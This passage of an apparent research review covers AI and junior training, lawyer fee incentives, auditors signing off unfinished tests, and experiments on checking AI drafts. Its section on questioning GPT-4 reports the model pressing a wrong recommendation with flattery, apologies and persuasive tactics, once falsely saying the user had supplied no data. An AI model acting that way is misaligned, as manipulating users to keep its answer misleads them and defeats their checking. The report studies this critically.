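| Expertise leverage ratio | none | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Junior's starting output | $147,000 | $221,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Length of training | 10 years | 10 years | 4.1 years | 1.2 years |
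| Value to the firm | $1.47m | $2.21m | $1.22m | $0.47m |

With a ratio of 4, AI makes the junior 50% more valuable to the firm. With a ratio of 1.5, training is shorter and earns the firm less than before, but the firm still gains from it. As the ratio approaches 1, the gain shrinks towards zero. Garicano (2025) warns in *AI and the Future of Talent*, his slides for a September 2025 conference, that a collapse is more likely where onboarding costs are high. If it costs $500,000 to recruit and onboard a junior, the firm in the last column stops hiring juniors.

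A ratio below e doesn't always make training less profitable. If the graduate produced $600,000 and the novice at the threshold $400,000, the ratio would again be 1.5, but the junior would be worth $1.62 million to the firm, more than before AI. So training is guaranteed to be safe only when the ratio is above e.

Surprisingly, shorter training does not harm checking in this model, because the graduate in the third column takes four years instead of ten to learn everything the expert can teach. The supply of checkers falls only if firms stop hiring or if people can't learn that fast.

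An earlier version of Garicano and Rayo's paper defined the ratio as the value of a graduate using AI divided by what AI produces on its own, and Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) still describes it that way. The old and new ratios can fall on opposite sides of e (about 2.72) if a novice at the threshold, working with AI, produces more than AI alone. For example, if a graduate using AI produces $600,000, AI alone $200,000 and the novice $240,000, the old ratio is 3 and the new one is 2.5.

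A law firm could not simply put its billing figures into either formula, because its associates draw large salaries during training, whereas the junior in the model hands over everything they produce. The model is more useful for comparing two effects of AI, which Rayo calls the floor and the ceiling in the Kellogg interview. AI raises the floor, the level at which a junior becomes useful, and the ceiling, the level an expert can reach. A firm that considers only the higher floor will underestimate what a trainee is worth.

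### Whom juniors learn from

Garicano and Rayo model one expert and one junior, while Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models a market in which novices compete to work for the best experts. Everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Each novice works beside one expert and acquires exactly that expert's level of skill. Because an expert needs more than one novice, the best experts' skills spread to more people with each generation, while the least skilled experts employ nobody and their methods are lost.

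Novices accept lower pay to work for a better expert because they will earn more later. Training with the best experts is worth more than the novice's labour, so novices would pay to work for them. But novices have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings, so the wage can't fall below zero. Ide interprets a zero wage loosely, to include long hours at modest pay. More novices therefore want these positions than can get them. Ide mentions that McKinsey accepts 0.6 percent of applicants and Boston Consulting Group 1 percent, but acknowledges that screening for ability also plays a part.

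When machines take over some of the novices' tasks in Ide's numerical example, the number of novices each working expert needs falls from 1.7 to 1.2. There are as many experts as novices, so the most skilled 59 percent of experts employ all the novices before the change, and the most skilled 83 percent do afterwards. Every novice still has a job, but more of them learn from weaker experts.

Output jumps at first because the machines are more productive than novices and more experts can work. With Ide's numbers, output is initially 68 percent higher than it would have been without the new technology. But growth drops from 30 percent per period to under 10 percent, so the gain shrinks to 41 percent after one period and 19 percent after two, and is gone after three. Based on Ide's discount factor, a period is probably about ten years, so the gain lasts roughly three decades.

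The best experts have no reason to prevent this, because they gain from automating and the loss falls on novices who would have paid for the lost places if they could. In the same example, Ide's formula implies that the total income of present and future generations, discounted to the date of the change, falls by about 17 percent even before the cost of the machines. The result depends on the weight given to future income, and below a certain weight automation is worthwhile despite the slower growth.

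The opposite can happen if automation lets each expert take on more work. Say a partner runs two projects with four juniors on each, and AI cuts that to three. If the partner still runs two projects, the number of juniors learning from them falls from eight to six. If the time saved allows a third project, the number rises to nine, and the partner's skills spread faster than before.

Ide finds that machines can make room for more juniors only if they are much better than juniors and supervision doesn't simply add up person by person. If every junior takes a fixed slice of the partner's time, better machines can't make room for more of them. Farach's minimum share of a manager's time per subordinate would have the same effect. The need to check AI drafts makes room for more juniors harder to achieve in professional firms. Ide assumes that machines need less supervision than juniors because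 they are more productive, but a fast AI draft with a hidden error may need more of the partner's time than a junior's slow one.

New junior work could also offset the loss. Spreadsheets took over clerks' arithmetic but created jobs for junior analysts in cleaning data and auditing formulas. In Ide's model, such new tasks raise growth because the best experts hire more novices. Checking AI drafts could become one of these tasks if juniors do it alongside a partner and clients pay for it.

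There is some evidence that a first job matters as much as Ide supposes, though none of it concerns AI. Ide cites Oyer (2006), who showed that economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and still published less later on. Arellano-Bover (2024) found that young Spanish workers whose first employer was large earned more for years afterwards, and further evidence suggested that better training was part of the reason.

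The size of the losses in Ide's example is less reliable than their direction. In the basic model, all growth comes from copying the best experts, and there is always someone better to copy. Ide also considers a version with imperfect copying, in which an expert with fewer novices may teach each of them better, offsetting part of the losses.

### The missing junior loop and the codifier's curse

Practice itself builds skill in the model of Catalini and colleagues. They write the growth of expertise as

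change in expertise = learning rate × study^γ × (work + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ) − depreciation × expertise

Here γ is the importance of theory in the field, and σ is how much an hour of simulation teaches compared with an hour of real work. Both are between 0 and 1. Study and practice multiply each other, so someone who gets no practice gains no expertise however much they study. In the missing junior loop, AI takes over junior work, and too little new expertise replaces what is lost as people forget or retire.

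Suppose γ is 0.3 and AI removes 80 percent of junior work. If nothing replaces that work, expertise eventually settles at 32 percent of its old level. If juniors spend the freed time on simulations that teach half as well as work, it settles at 70 percent. The decline is slow at first. With depreciation of 5 percent a year and no simulation, the firm still has about 85 percent of its original expertise after five years, so a managing partner might well conclude at that point that the change had done little harm.

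The codifier's curse is that people who are already experts help to automate their own jobs by doing the checking that AI requires. When a partner corrects an AI draft, the corrections record part of the partner's judgment, and the firm can use them to improve the system. In the economic model, the stock of knowledge available to AI grows with the time experts spend on work that machines can't yet measure, including checking.

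That is a curse for the expert, but clients might benefit. If a partner's corrections teach the system to stop citing overruled cases, there are fewer such errors to catch. Catalini and colleagues expect the overall effect to be bad because AI's capacity to produce work would grow while the supply of people able to check it shrinks. The severity depends on whether experts' corrections capture the judgment needed for checking or mostly the parts of the work that were already easy to check, which their model doesn't establish.

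Other economists working on the same problem in 2026 have identified different kinds of damage. According to Ide, Acemoglu and colleagues show that AI agents can replace people's own effort to learn and so erode the stock of public knowledge, which could happen even at a firm that hires as many juniors as ever. Afrouzi and colleagues study how automation and new tasks affect learning on the job and the step from worker to manager. Friebel and colleagues look at the number of juniors per senior and find that the arrival of AI can cause hiring freezes followed by swings in hiring. Their result suggests that a fall in junior hiring could be temporary, but a firm that hires nobody for three years will later lack the managers who would have come from those years' hires.

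### Is routine work what teaches?

The theories differ on what routine work was for. Catalini and colleagues treat it as the way juniors learn. Ide treats it as a way for juniors to work near an expert, and notes that automating tasks that involve no contact with the expert does not harm learning. Garicano and Rayo treat it as what juniors give in exchange for training, and say explicitly that taking part in production does not determine how fast someone learns. Fudenberg and Rayo (2019), in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, go further and let apprentices earn their training through tasks unrelated to the knowledge they are acquiring.

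Roberts and Wilkins think a first-year associate who reviews thousands of documents learns what normal clauses look like and where to find risks. But they also admit that nobody has shown that exhausted associates reading documents in a warehouse at three in the morning learn much from it. Both could be true if an associate learns a great deal from the first few hundred documents and very little from the next few thousand.

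A study that Ide cites suggests that contact with experts helps junior workers learn. Emanuel and colleagues (2026) used office closures and a later return to the office at a large American company to compare software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues with those who didn't. Younger engineers near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Both groups were doing the job, so practice alone does not explain the difference.

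If routine work was mainly what juniors gave firms in return for training, money can replace it. Juniors could agree to work at lower pay for some years after training, or governments could subsidise their wages, as Rayo suggests in the Kellogg interview. Garicano mentions that Singapore refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs for some certified training. But if juniors learned by doing the routine work, the money also has to fund another kind of practice.

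### Simulated practice

Catalini and colleagues expect AI to generate realistic, personalised exercises that teach far more efficiently than ordinary work. But their equation caps σ at 1, so in their model an hour of simulation can never teach more than an hour of work. If the cap is wrong, juniors could become experts faster than they did before AI.

Roberts and Wilkins doubt that simulation alone is enough to train people. They argue that people learn differently when a client's money or freedom depends on the result, and that pilots trained in simulators still have to start as co-pilots. This is an argument against replacing all real work with simulation, which few firms would do. A mix of exercises and supervised client work seems much more plausible, but how little client work is enough remains an open question.

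Somebody also has to pay for simulated practice. If an associate spends 300 hours a year on exercises that clients would otherwise have bought at $300 an hour, the firm gives up $90,000 in fees. If AI already does that work, the firm gives up no fees but still pays the associate for hours it can't bill. In either case, the associate can later take the skills to another firm, which is the problem Becker described.

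### Will anyone still need human checkers?

A shortage of experts in the 2030s matters only if firms still need them. Garicano told Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, that if AI is still imperfect in ten or fifteen years, there may be nobody able to supervise it. In one scenario in his slides, AI works on its own at expert level, and firms keep only a tiny group of specialists for the problems it can't solve. He classed the AI of September 2025 as mostly low-level. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the expert-level scenario deserves more weight now than he gave it.

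Roberts and Wilkins think better AI will make expertise more necessary because the remaining errors will be harder to spot. Those errors may be harder to spot, but a firm also considers how many there are. If better AI cut the share of drafts with a serious error from 10 percent to 1 percent, the average error would have to cause a loss of about $133,000, up from about $13,300, to justify a $1,200 check. A firm could then rationally stop checking most drafts, and would have less reason to train people to check them. It would still need a few trained checkers for its riskiest work, and a lawyer would still have to vouch for court filings unless the rules changed.

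Training takes so long that firms have to guess how reliable AI will be by the time it is finished. If they train too few people and AI stays unreliable, they can't make up the shortfall quickly. If they train too many and AI becomes reliable, they have wasted some money and young people's time. The first mistake looks worse for clients, but a firm may still risk training too few because it can hope to hire people its competitors have trained.

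### Predictions that data could test

Counts of junior jobs are the most common evidence on AI and training, but they do little to distinguish between these theories. A fall in junior employment fits several of them, and steady employment would not rule out Ide's theory.

If Garicano and Rayo are right, firms should shorten training and promote people sooner where AI has made juniors less useful but experts little more productive. Junior hiring should fall first where recruiting and onboarding are expensive, and hold up where AI has greatly raised the output of senior associates. If firms cut junior hiring just as much in fields where experts gain most from AI, that would count against the model.

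Testing Ide's model requires records of where each year's graduates start work and how many juniors each leading partner supervises. The model's warning applies if juniors move from the top firms to weaker ones, and its favourable case applies if leading partners start to supervise more juniors. Ide cites press reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but these reports are anecdotal, and a weak job market could produce the same pattern without AI.

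The missing junior loop predicts that people of equal seniority will differ in skill depending on whether they trained before or after their firms adopted AI. Researchers could test this by giving the same flawed drafts to lawyers from both groups, all with five years' experience, and counting the errors each group finds without help. If the codifier's curse holds, firms' own records should show fewer of the errors that partners used to correct and fewer partner hours spent on checking.

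Most of these results will take years to appear. At the promotion pace of Maister's Guru Associates, a junior who joined in 2024 would become a manager in 2028 and a partner in 2032.

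## Studies of how pay and workload changed effort before generative AI

Before generative AI, economists had tested one part of this theory, how a lawyer's fee affects the lawyer's effort. The best evidence comes from American criminal courts, where states pay private lawyers to defend people who can't afford their own. A state can change the fee for many lawyers at once while their work stays much the same, so the fee's effect is easier to isolate than in a commercial firm.

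### Fixed fees in North Carolina

Lawyers on North Carolina's appointment lists take cases in rotation and generally can't refuse one. Until June 2017, nearly every county that used these lawyers paid them an hourly rate, which was $55 for misdemeanours (less serious crimes). Six counties then switched to a fixed fee for each case finished in the lower trial court, such as $185 for an ordinary misdemeanour. The state based the fees on the average hours lawyers had been reporting, so average pay barely changed. According to the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services' *Report on Model Fee Schedule* (2018), a non-traffic misdemeanour in those counties had cost an average of $182.40 under hourly pay.

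Lee (2021), in *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense*, compared these six counties with 74 that kept hourly pay, using 165,526 cases from 2015 to 2019. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the counties that kept hourly pay from the change over the same period in the counties that switched. The difference is the effect of the switch, provided that outcomes in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

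| Measure | Average before | Effect of the fixed fee |
|---|---|---|
| Cases ending in conviction | 44.6% | +4.7 points |
| Cases ending in a guilty plea | 40.1% | +4.7 points |
| Convictions on the most serious charge | 28.7% | +4.4 points |
| Cases dismissed | 53.4% | −4.0 points |
| Defendants sent to jail | 12.6% | +4.6 points |
| Hours reported per case | 3.7 | −11% |
| Days from first meeting to end of case | 106 | −25% |
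| Cases finished on the day of the first meeting | 12.0% | +4.3 points |

In relative terms, convictions rose by 11 percent and jail sentences by 37 percent. Lee gives the same figures in the summary of a newer draft, *Compensation and Incentives in Public Defense*.

Jail sentences rose more than the extra convictions alone would explain. Before the switch, about 28 percent of convictions led to jail. At that rate, 4.7 more convictions in every hundred cases would add 1.3 jail sentences, but the actual increase was 4.6. Weaker bargaining with prosecutors might explain the rest, and would also fit the rise in convictions on the most serious charge.

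Only six counties switched, so a chance event in one or two of them could look like an effect of the fee. To test this, Lee drew 1,000 random groups of six counties and calculated the effect as if each group had switched. Fewer than 1 percent of these groups showed a change in jail sentences as large as the real one, compared with about 7 percent for convictions. The evidence for an effect on jail sentences is therefore stronger than the evidence for an effect on convictions.

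Lee explains the results with a model of a lawyer who cares partly about money and partly about the client. The weight on the client is θ, between 0 and 1. The lawyer keeps adding effort until the gain from a little more equals its cost:

hourly pay: (1 − θ) × pay for the extra time + θ × benefit to the client = cost of the extra effort

fixed fee: θ × benefit to the client = cost of the extra effort

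A lawyer who cares only about the client works equally hard under both pay schemes, while one who cares only about money does the minimum needed to stay on the list. An 11 percent fall in hours suggests that most of these lawyers cared about their clients, or that a short case requires a lot of unavoidable work. Male lawyers cut their reported hours by 14 percent, while those of female lawyers barely changed.

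The fee could also have affected who took the cases. In Macon County, every lawyer on the list to represent parents in child-welfare cases had left it within seven months, and the district attorney reported losing most of the experienced lawyers. Across the six counties, Lee found that lawyers with steady private work were 9 percentage points more likely to stop taking appointed cases, but found no significant change in the number of lawyers or their average experience. The results were similar among lawyers who took cases regularly both before and after the switch, so most of the effect seems to come from the same lawyers changing how they worked.

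The amount of the fee probably mattered as well as its type. The same $185 fee was a raise of about 21 percent in Lincoln County, where the average misdemeanour had paid $152.55, and a cut of about 28 percent in Macon, where it had paid $258.66. When the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services surveyed 70 lawyers, none of the nine from Lincoln thought the scheme affected the quality of their work, while all ten from Macon did. But in Davidson County, where the fee was a raise of about 10 percent, 43 percent of the lawyers saw an effect on quality. These are the opinions of a few lawyers in each county, some of whom had an interest in higher pay.

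Macon and another small county, Watauga, withdrew in early 2019. The other four still paid fixed fees in September 2025, according to the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services' *IDS-Approved Exceptions to the New Variable Hourly Rates* (2025). The scheme has always made exceptions for long cases. Under the office's *Uniform Fee Schedule* (2026), a lawyer who has worked an exceptional number of hours can send the judge a detailed time sheet and ask for exceptional pay. Lee left such cases out of the main comparison. That could by itself lower the average hours under fixed fees, but including them gave similar results.

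### Reported hours and real effort

Hourly pay rewards lawyers for recording time as well as for working. If lawyers padded their hours before the switch away from hourly pay and stopped afterwards, their reported hours would fall even if they worked just as hard.

In North Carolina, the bias may have gone the other way. Judges could cut a lawyer's bill, sometimes in open court, and in a 2019 state survey that Lee cites, over 46 percent of lawyers said that every month they reported fewer hours than they had worked in some cases. If they stopped doing so once their pay no longer depended on hours, the real fall in effort was larger than 11 percent. Lee also found that the share of cases with a whole number of hours fell by 19 percentage points after the switch. Lawyers are supposed to record time in six-minute steps, so this fall suggests that they kept more careful records under the fixed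 fee. The earlier records were rough, so the 11 percent figure could be too high or too low.

Lawyers can pad their hours more easily than they can misreport the dates of a case. Under the fixed fee, about 16 percent of cases ended on the day the lawyer first met the client, up from 12 percent. Some judges and clerks welcomed the faster pace and told the state that the courts were running more efficiently, partly because lawyers asked for fewer postponements. But many lawyers reported pressure to spend less time on cases, and some said that colleagues were less likely to visit clients in jail or prepare for trial. More defendants also went to jail, so greater efficiency probably doesn't fully explain the faster pace.

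Padding is a bigger worry in South Carolina, where reported hours fell much further. Until November 2012, the state paid appointed lawyers $40 or $50 an hour for work outside court and $60 or $75 in court. It then switched to a flat $900 a case, about $100 more than the average case had paid. Schwall (2017), in *A Study of How Different Incentive Systems Can Impact Criminal Defense*, used more than 20,000 cases from 2006 to 2014 and adjusted for the lawyer, the county and the seriousness of the charge. Lawyers reported 48 percent fewer hours under the fixed fee, or about 33 percent fewer when Schwall compared only the year before the change with the year after.

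The whole state switched at once, leaving no counties that still paid by the hour, so Schwall could only compare the hours lawyers recorded before and after the change. The state also checked time sheets less strictly after the change. Some lawyers recorded one hour for every case, and Schwall excluded their cases because those entries probably didn't reflect the time they had worked.

Time in court is a better guide, because the judge can see whether the lawyer is there. After the switch, lawyers were about 25 percent less likely to go to court, and those who went reported about a third fewer hours there. Together these figures imply that court time per case fell by roughly half, close to the 48 percent fall in total hours. If padding explained most of that fall, court time should have fallen much less. English lawyers also spent less time preparing, arguing and waiting in court after a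 similar change, according to a 2007 study by Fenn and colleagues that Schwall cites.

South Carolina's defendants did not clearly suffer from the change. Schwall used difference-in-differences to compare outcomes for clients of private lawyers with those for clients of public defenders, who are salaried government lawyers and whose pay did not change. Average sentences fell from 31.0 to 26.4 months for clients of private lawyers and from 24.4 to 22.8 months for clients of public defenders. The fall was 3 months larger for clients of private lawyers, but this difference was not statistically significant. Schwall also found no significant change in guilty pleas or in how often defendants received a lesser charge.

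Schwall concludes that the quality of defence does not depend on how the lawyer is paid, but the data are too weak to support this. The court records cover ten counties and do not separate appointed private lawyers from those hired by defendants. If only half of the private lawyers' cases were appointed, any real effect would look half as large. Besides changing the fee, the state began to choose lawyers by contract and could drop those who performed badly, whereas the old system had required almost every lawyer to take part. Better selection and the threat of losing future cases could have offset the weaker incentive.

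In *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?*, Agan, Freedman and Owens (2021) compared the same Texas lawyers' court-appointed and privately hired cases. They attribute most of the gap in outcomes between appointed and hired lawyers to differences between the cases and to the same lawyer getting different results in the two kinds of case, and less of it to bad lawyers taking appointed work. Because paying clients differ from appointed ones in many ways, including the amount of the fee and the freedom to choose the lawyer, this is weaker evidence than the North Carolina comparison about the effect of the type of fee.

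### Auditors who sign for work they haven't done

An auditor who signs for a test that nobody carried out is acting much like a partner who signs an AI draft without reading it. *Auditor Responses to Cost Controls* (Pierce and Sweeney, 2003) describes how this happens in auditing. A manager or partner approves a list of tests and a time budget for the audit, and staff sign off each test as they finish it. Competition has pushed down fees, and staff time is the main cost, so the budget may be too short for all the tests. An auditor who runs out of time can ask for more, go over budget, work extra hours without recording them, or skip a test and sign for it anyway.

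Researchers call the last of these premature sign-off. The term applies only if the omitted test was required, no other test covered it, and the auditor did not note the omission.

Many auditors admit to signing off on audit tests they skipped. *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-off in Western Europe* (Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues, 2002) collects the earlier results. Among 409 auditors surveyed by Raghunathan (1991) in *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, about 58 percent had done this at some point in their careers. In a 1997 study by Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing, 78 percent of 119 audit seniors, who rank just below managers, had done it at least once in the previous year. Because these figures count auditors rather than skipped tests, an auditor who signed for one skipped test in a year counts the same as one who did it every week. Raghunathan judged the practice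 "not uncommon" but not frequent.

McNair's 1991 survey of 150 staff accountants gives a lower figure for premature sign-off and also covers less serious ways of meeting a budget. The table shows some of the results, with the penalty firms enforced for each practice.

| Behaviour | Penalty | Share who admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Took work home without charging for it | None | 67% |
| Reported fewer hours than worked | None | 63% |
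| Accepted a weak explanation from the client | Counselling | 60% |
| Did not pursue questionable items | Counselling | 43% |
| Reviewed work superficially | Dismissal | 35% |
| Signed off work not done | Dismissal | 21% |

Fewer accountants admitted to the behaviour with the heaviest penalties. The penalties may have deterred it, or people may have been less willing to admit to something that could get them fired. Superficial reviews were also more common than false signatures, and they are harder to detect because the reviewer did open the file.

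### Time budgets, rewards and rank

Tight time budgets appear to be a large part of why auditors take shortcuts, though the evidence is mixed on which shortcuts they affect. Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, surveyed 260 audit seniors in Ireland and found that shortcuts increased sharply as budgets came to seem unattainable. In New Zealand, Gundry and Liyanarachchi (2007), in *Time budget pressure, auditors' personality type, and the incidence of reduced audit quality practices*, linked time pressure to premature sign-off but not to accepting weak explanations from clients. Coram, Ng and Woodliff (2004), in *The Effect of Risk Misstatement on the Propensity to Commit Reduced Audit Quality Acts*, found that time pressure made auditors accept doubtful evidence. They also found that auditors were more likely to cut sample sizes when the risk of an error in the accounts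 was low.

That last result is roughly consistent with the checking inequality, since a check is worth less where errors are rare. But this holds only if the auditor has judged the risk correctly.

Auditors also take shortcuts for reasons other than tight time budgets. Pierce and Sweeney surveyed trainees at four of the five largest firms in Ireland in 1999 and received 130 usable replies, a response rate of 41 percent. Compared with the earlier Irish survey, auditors took fewer shortcuts in response to tight budgets, but shortcuts as a whole had become more frequent, so something else must have driven the increase. In Britain, Willett and Page (1996), in *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices*, asked newly qualified accountants about the reasons for shortcuts. Budget pressure was the most common, cited by 60.5 percent, but 41.1 percent mentioned work that seemed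 unimportant and 30.3 percent mentioned boring work. Checking yet another citation in a draft might well seem both unimportant and boring, especially if all the earlier ones were correct.

Rewards seem to affect how auditors record their time more than whether they sign off work they have not finished. In *Underreporting and premature sign-off in public accounting*, accountants who expected a reward were more likely to under-report their hours, but not more likely to sign off early. Arnold and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave 200 partners and managers in seven European countries a case about an auditor under time pressure. Respondents thought the auditor was more likely to under-report if he or she had a history of missing budgets, but this history did not have the same effect on premature sign-off. Both results suggest that many auditors see a false signature as a moral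 matter, not only as a question of costs and benefits. Models that assume employees compare payoffs may therefore overstate how readily people skip a check they regard as a duty.

Studies disagree on whether more senior people are more careful. Raghunathan found that senior staff were the most likely to sign off early, but Gundry and Liyanarachchi found more questionable practices in the lower ranks. Pierce and Sweeney found no significant difference between juniors and seniors, though their seniors had only about one more year of training. These surveys are based on individuals' reports of their own conduct and do not relate it to errors in the finished audit, so they can't show whether an audit team with more partner hours, or fewer juniors per partner, would let fewer errors through.

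### When checking takes longer than the records show

Unrecorded hours can make the next budget tighter. Planners base each year's budget on the hours recorded the year before, so an auditor who finishes the work at home without recording it makes the job look quicker than it was. The next team gets less time, and more of its members have to choose between hiding hours and skipping tests. *The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour* surveyed 145 auditors at Britain's four largest firms. They thought under-reporting hours was wrong but did it knowingly when budgets were tight, often by working in their own time or recording client work as time not charged to any client.

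The same could happen with AI drafts. Suppose a proper check takes four hours and the firm budgets three. A conscientious junior does the last hour in the evening and records only three. The firm concludes that three hours were enough and, expecting the next version of the AI to be better, budgets two. A less conscientious junior, or the same one on a busier evening, then stops after two hours and signs off on the draft.

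AI could also relieve the pressure. If it cuts ten hours of drafting to half an hour and the firm still allows four hours for checking, staff have no need to hide hours or cut corners. The Irish results suggest that these behaviours depend on whether people think they can do the work in the time allowed. A firm that cuts the time budget in line with drafting speed, without allowing for checking, would recreate the conditions in which auditors signed for tests they had not done.

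### Differences from commercial work

Schwall models a lawyer negotiating a plea deal and finds that, other things equal, one on a fixed fee will accept a longer sentence for the client than one paid by the hour. The difference may disappear if effort on this case improves the lawyer's chance of getting the next one. A poor defendant in North Carolina gets the next lawyer on the list and can't reward a careful one with more work. A commercial firm on a fixed fee has more to lose from a bad draft, because a company can take its business elsewhere.

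But the prospect of future business gives a firm a reason to work carefully only if the client can recognise poor work. Defendants at least learn their sentence, while the buyer of a credence good may never find out about an error. The effect found in North Carolina is therefore likely to be smaller when the client is a large company with its own lawyers, and perhaps no smaller when the client can't judge the report.

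Appointed lawyers are also much poorer than partners in commercial firms. In the state survey that Lee cites, they kept an average of $15.62 an hour after overheads, and 84 percent reported some financial hardship. A partner who bills $600 an hour is under less financial strain but can lose far more income from an unpaid hour.

Audits also differ from legal and consulting work because the company pays for the audit but investors rely on it. The company's managers may be happy with a lenient audit, whereas a client who pays for a legal brief wants it to be right. Auditors may therefore face less pressure from clients to check thoroughly than lawyers do, although regulators inspect their files.

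None of these researchers measured checking itself. In North Carolina, the 11 percent fall in hours amounts to about 25 minutes a case. The cut would not harm the client if it came from time spent waiting in a courtroom, but it could decide the case if it came from time spent reading the police report. An AI draft leaves little drafting time to cut, so a lawyer who wants to save 25 minutes is more likely to take them from the check.

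An auditor who signs off on a test early knows it was never done, but a lawyer who files an AI draft unread may sincerely believe it is sound, because the draft looks finished and earlier ones were fine. The moral reluctance that seems to restrain auditors would therefore not restrain that lawyer in the same way. Requiring lawyers to sign for each citation would make a skipped check harder to overlook, but the audit surveys suggest that some would sign anyway if they had no time to look the citations up.

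## Experiments on people checking AI output

People who read an AI draft may still miss its errors. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments on how easily this happens and what helps people notice the errors. How much this matters to a firm depends first on how often the drafts are wrong.

### How often AI tools make mistakes

In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Depending on the tool, 17 to 33 percent of the answers were false or cited a source that did not support them. Those figures are now dated, and later results look better. In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compared ChatGPT and three specialist legal tools with lawyers on about 200 research questions. The tools answered about 80 percent of the questions accurately, compared with about 70 percent for lawyers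 working without AI.

In a 2025 test by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent of the answers that four popular AI assistants gave to questions about the news.

Models have improved quickly since then, so today's error rates are probably lower. But even a low error rate per statement can leave errors in many drafts. If a brief rests on 20 legal propositions and the AI gets each one right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 18 percent of such briefs would contain at least one error. Those errors would reach the client if the person checking the draft missed them.

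### A case that GPT-4 got wrong

The best-known experiment took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in May and June 2023. *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, and Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the results. The researchers gave 758 consultants realistic tasks and randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write instructions for it.

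About half of the consultants had to develop and market a new shoe, a task that GPT-4 could do well. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more of the subtasks than those without it and worked about 25 percent faster, and graders rated their work about 32 percent higher. Consultants who scored in the bottom half of an earlier test, done without AI, improved by 31 percent, compared with 11 percent for those in the top half.

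The other 373 consultants had up to an hour to advise the head of a fictional clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders. GPT-4 processed the surface figures correctly but missed an insight in the interviews that changed the answer. Graders marked each recommendation right or wrong.

| Group | Right | Wrong |
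|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4 and overview | 60.0% | 40.0% |

On average, consultants with GPT-4 were right 19 percentage points less often than those without it. Both groups had the same spreadsheet and interviews, so the consultants with GPT-4 could have caught the mistake without further research. Harvard Business School attributes the failure to over-reliance on the AI's analysis.

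The overview did not help and may have done harm, but with roughly 124 people in each group, the 10.6-point gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. The gap between consultants with and without AI is far too large to be due to chance.

These consultants also had ordinary career incentives to do well. Everyone who took part fully received recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, and BCG told the committee overseeing their careers who had performed best. These incentives were not enough to prevent the errors. The experiment can't show whether stronger ones would have been enough, because all three groups had the same incentives.

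The researchers chose the brand case because GPT-4 would struggle with it, so the 19 points are not an estimate of how often AI misleads consultants. A current model might well solve the case. The result is better evidence of how people handle plausible wrong answers, which will matter as long as models produce them. People's habits may also have changed, because most of these consultants had used generative AI for a few months at most by mid-2023.

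### Questioning the AI in the chat

Some of the consultants tried to check GPT-4's recommendation by questioning it in the same chat. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a follow-up study of 72 consultants who did this. The researchers logged the conversations, which included 4,339 prompts, and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

When consultants first asked for justification, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and detail in support of its original answer. If they pressed further, its replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of more care, but kept the same conclusion. After more questioning, the replies used a wider mix of arguments about GPT-4's credibility, its logic and its partnership with the user. One reply included an apology for the confusion and a statement that the consultant seemed not to have provided any financial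 data.

The number of participants is a little unclear, because Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants for the same study. The most likely explanation is that about 244 people worked on the case with GPT-4 and 72 of them tried to validate its answers. The prompt count fits this explanation. The 4,339 prompts would average about 18 each for 244 people, but 60 each for 72 people, or one a minute for the whole hour.

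Downes (2026), a writer on education technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the case may not have a correct answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4 was defending a reasonable position. The first objection is strong because a model's response to a challenge depends on its training, which developers have changed many times since 2023. The second is weaker because 84.5 percent of the consultants without AI gave the answer that the graders counted as right. That doesn't prove the graders were correct, but it suggests that the evidence in the case favored their answer.

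The study also had no comparison group in which GPT-4 answered challenges neutrally, so it can't show how many consultants would have corrected the recommendation if the replies had been less persuasive. The consultants who challenged GPT-4 hardest may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Still, the practical advice doesn't depend on how persuasive the model is. A consultant can learn more about the clothing company by rereading the interviews, but not by asking an AI system whether it is sure. Walsh reports that the researchers advise checking facts outside the chat and asking for neutral answers instead of confident ones. They also suggest that firms run separate "judge agents", AI systems whose only task is to criticise the output of others. The study did not test any of these remedies, and a judge agent could miss the same errors as the system that wrote the draft.

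### Highlighting possible errors

A firm can also change what the reviewer sees. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture. Researchers from MIT and Accenture tested whether coloured highlighting would make people read an AI draft more critically.

The participants were business research professionals. Each had 70 hours to submit two executive summaries of company profiles, a familiar kind of work that usually took one to two hours per summary without AI. They received text from ChatGPT, could use as much of it as they liked, and could consult any source. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

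- In the plain version, the text had no highlighting.
- In the error version, orange marked statements that might be untrue, and a note in blue listed items from the prompt that the text had left out.
- The full version added purple for statements that matched the prompt and other sources and were therefore probably right.

People with the plain version missed more errors than those with highlighting, 31 percent more in the first task and 10 percent more in the second. The difference was larger for omissions. People with the plain version noticed 17 percent of them, compared with 48 percent with full highlighting and 54 percent with the error version.

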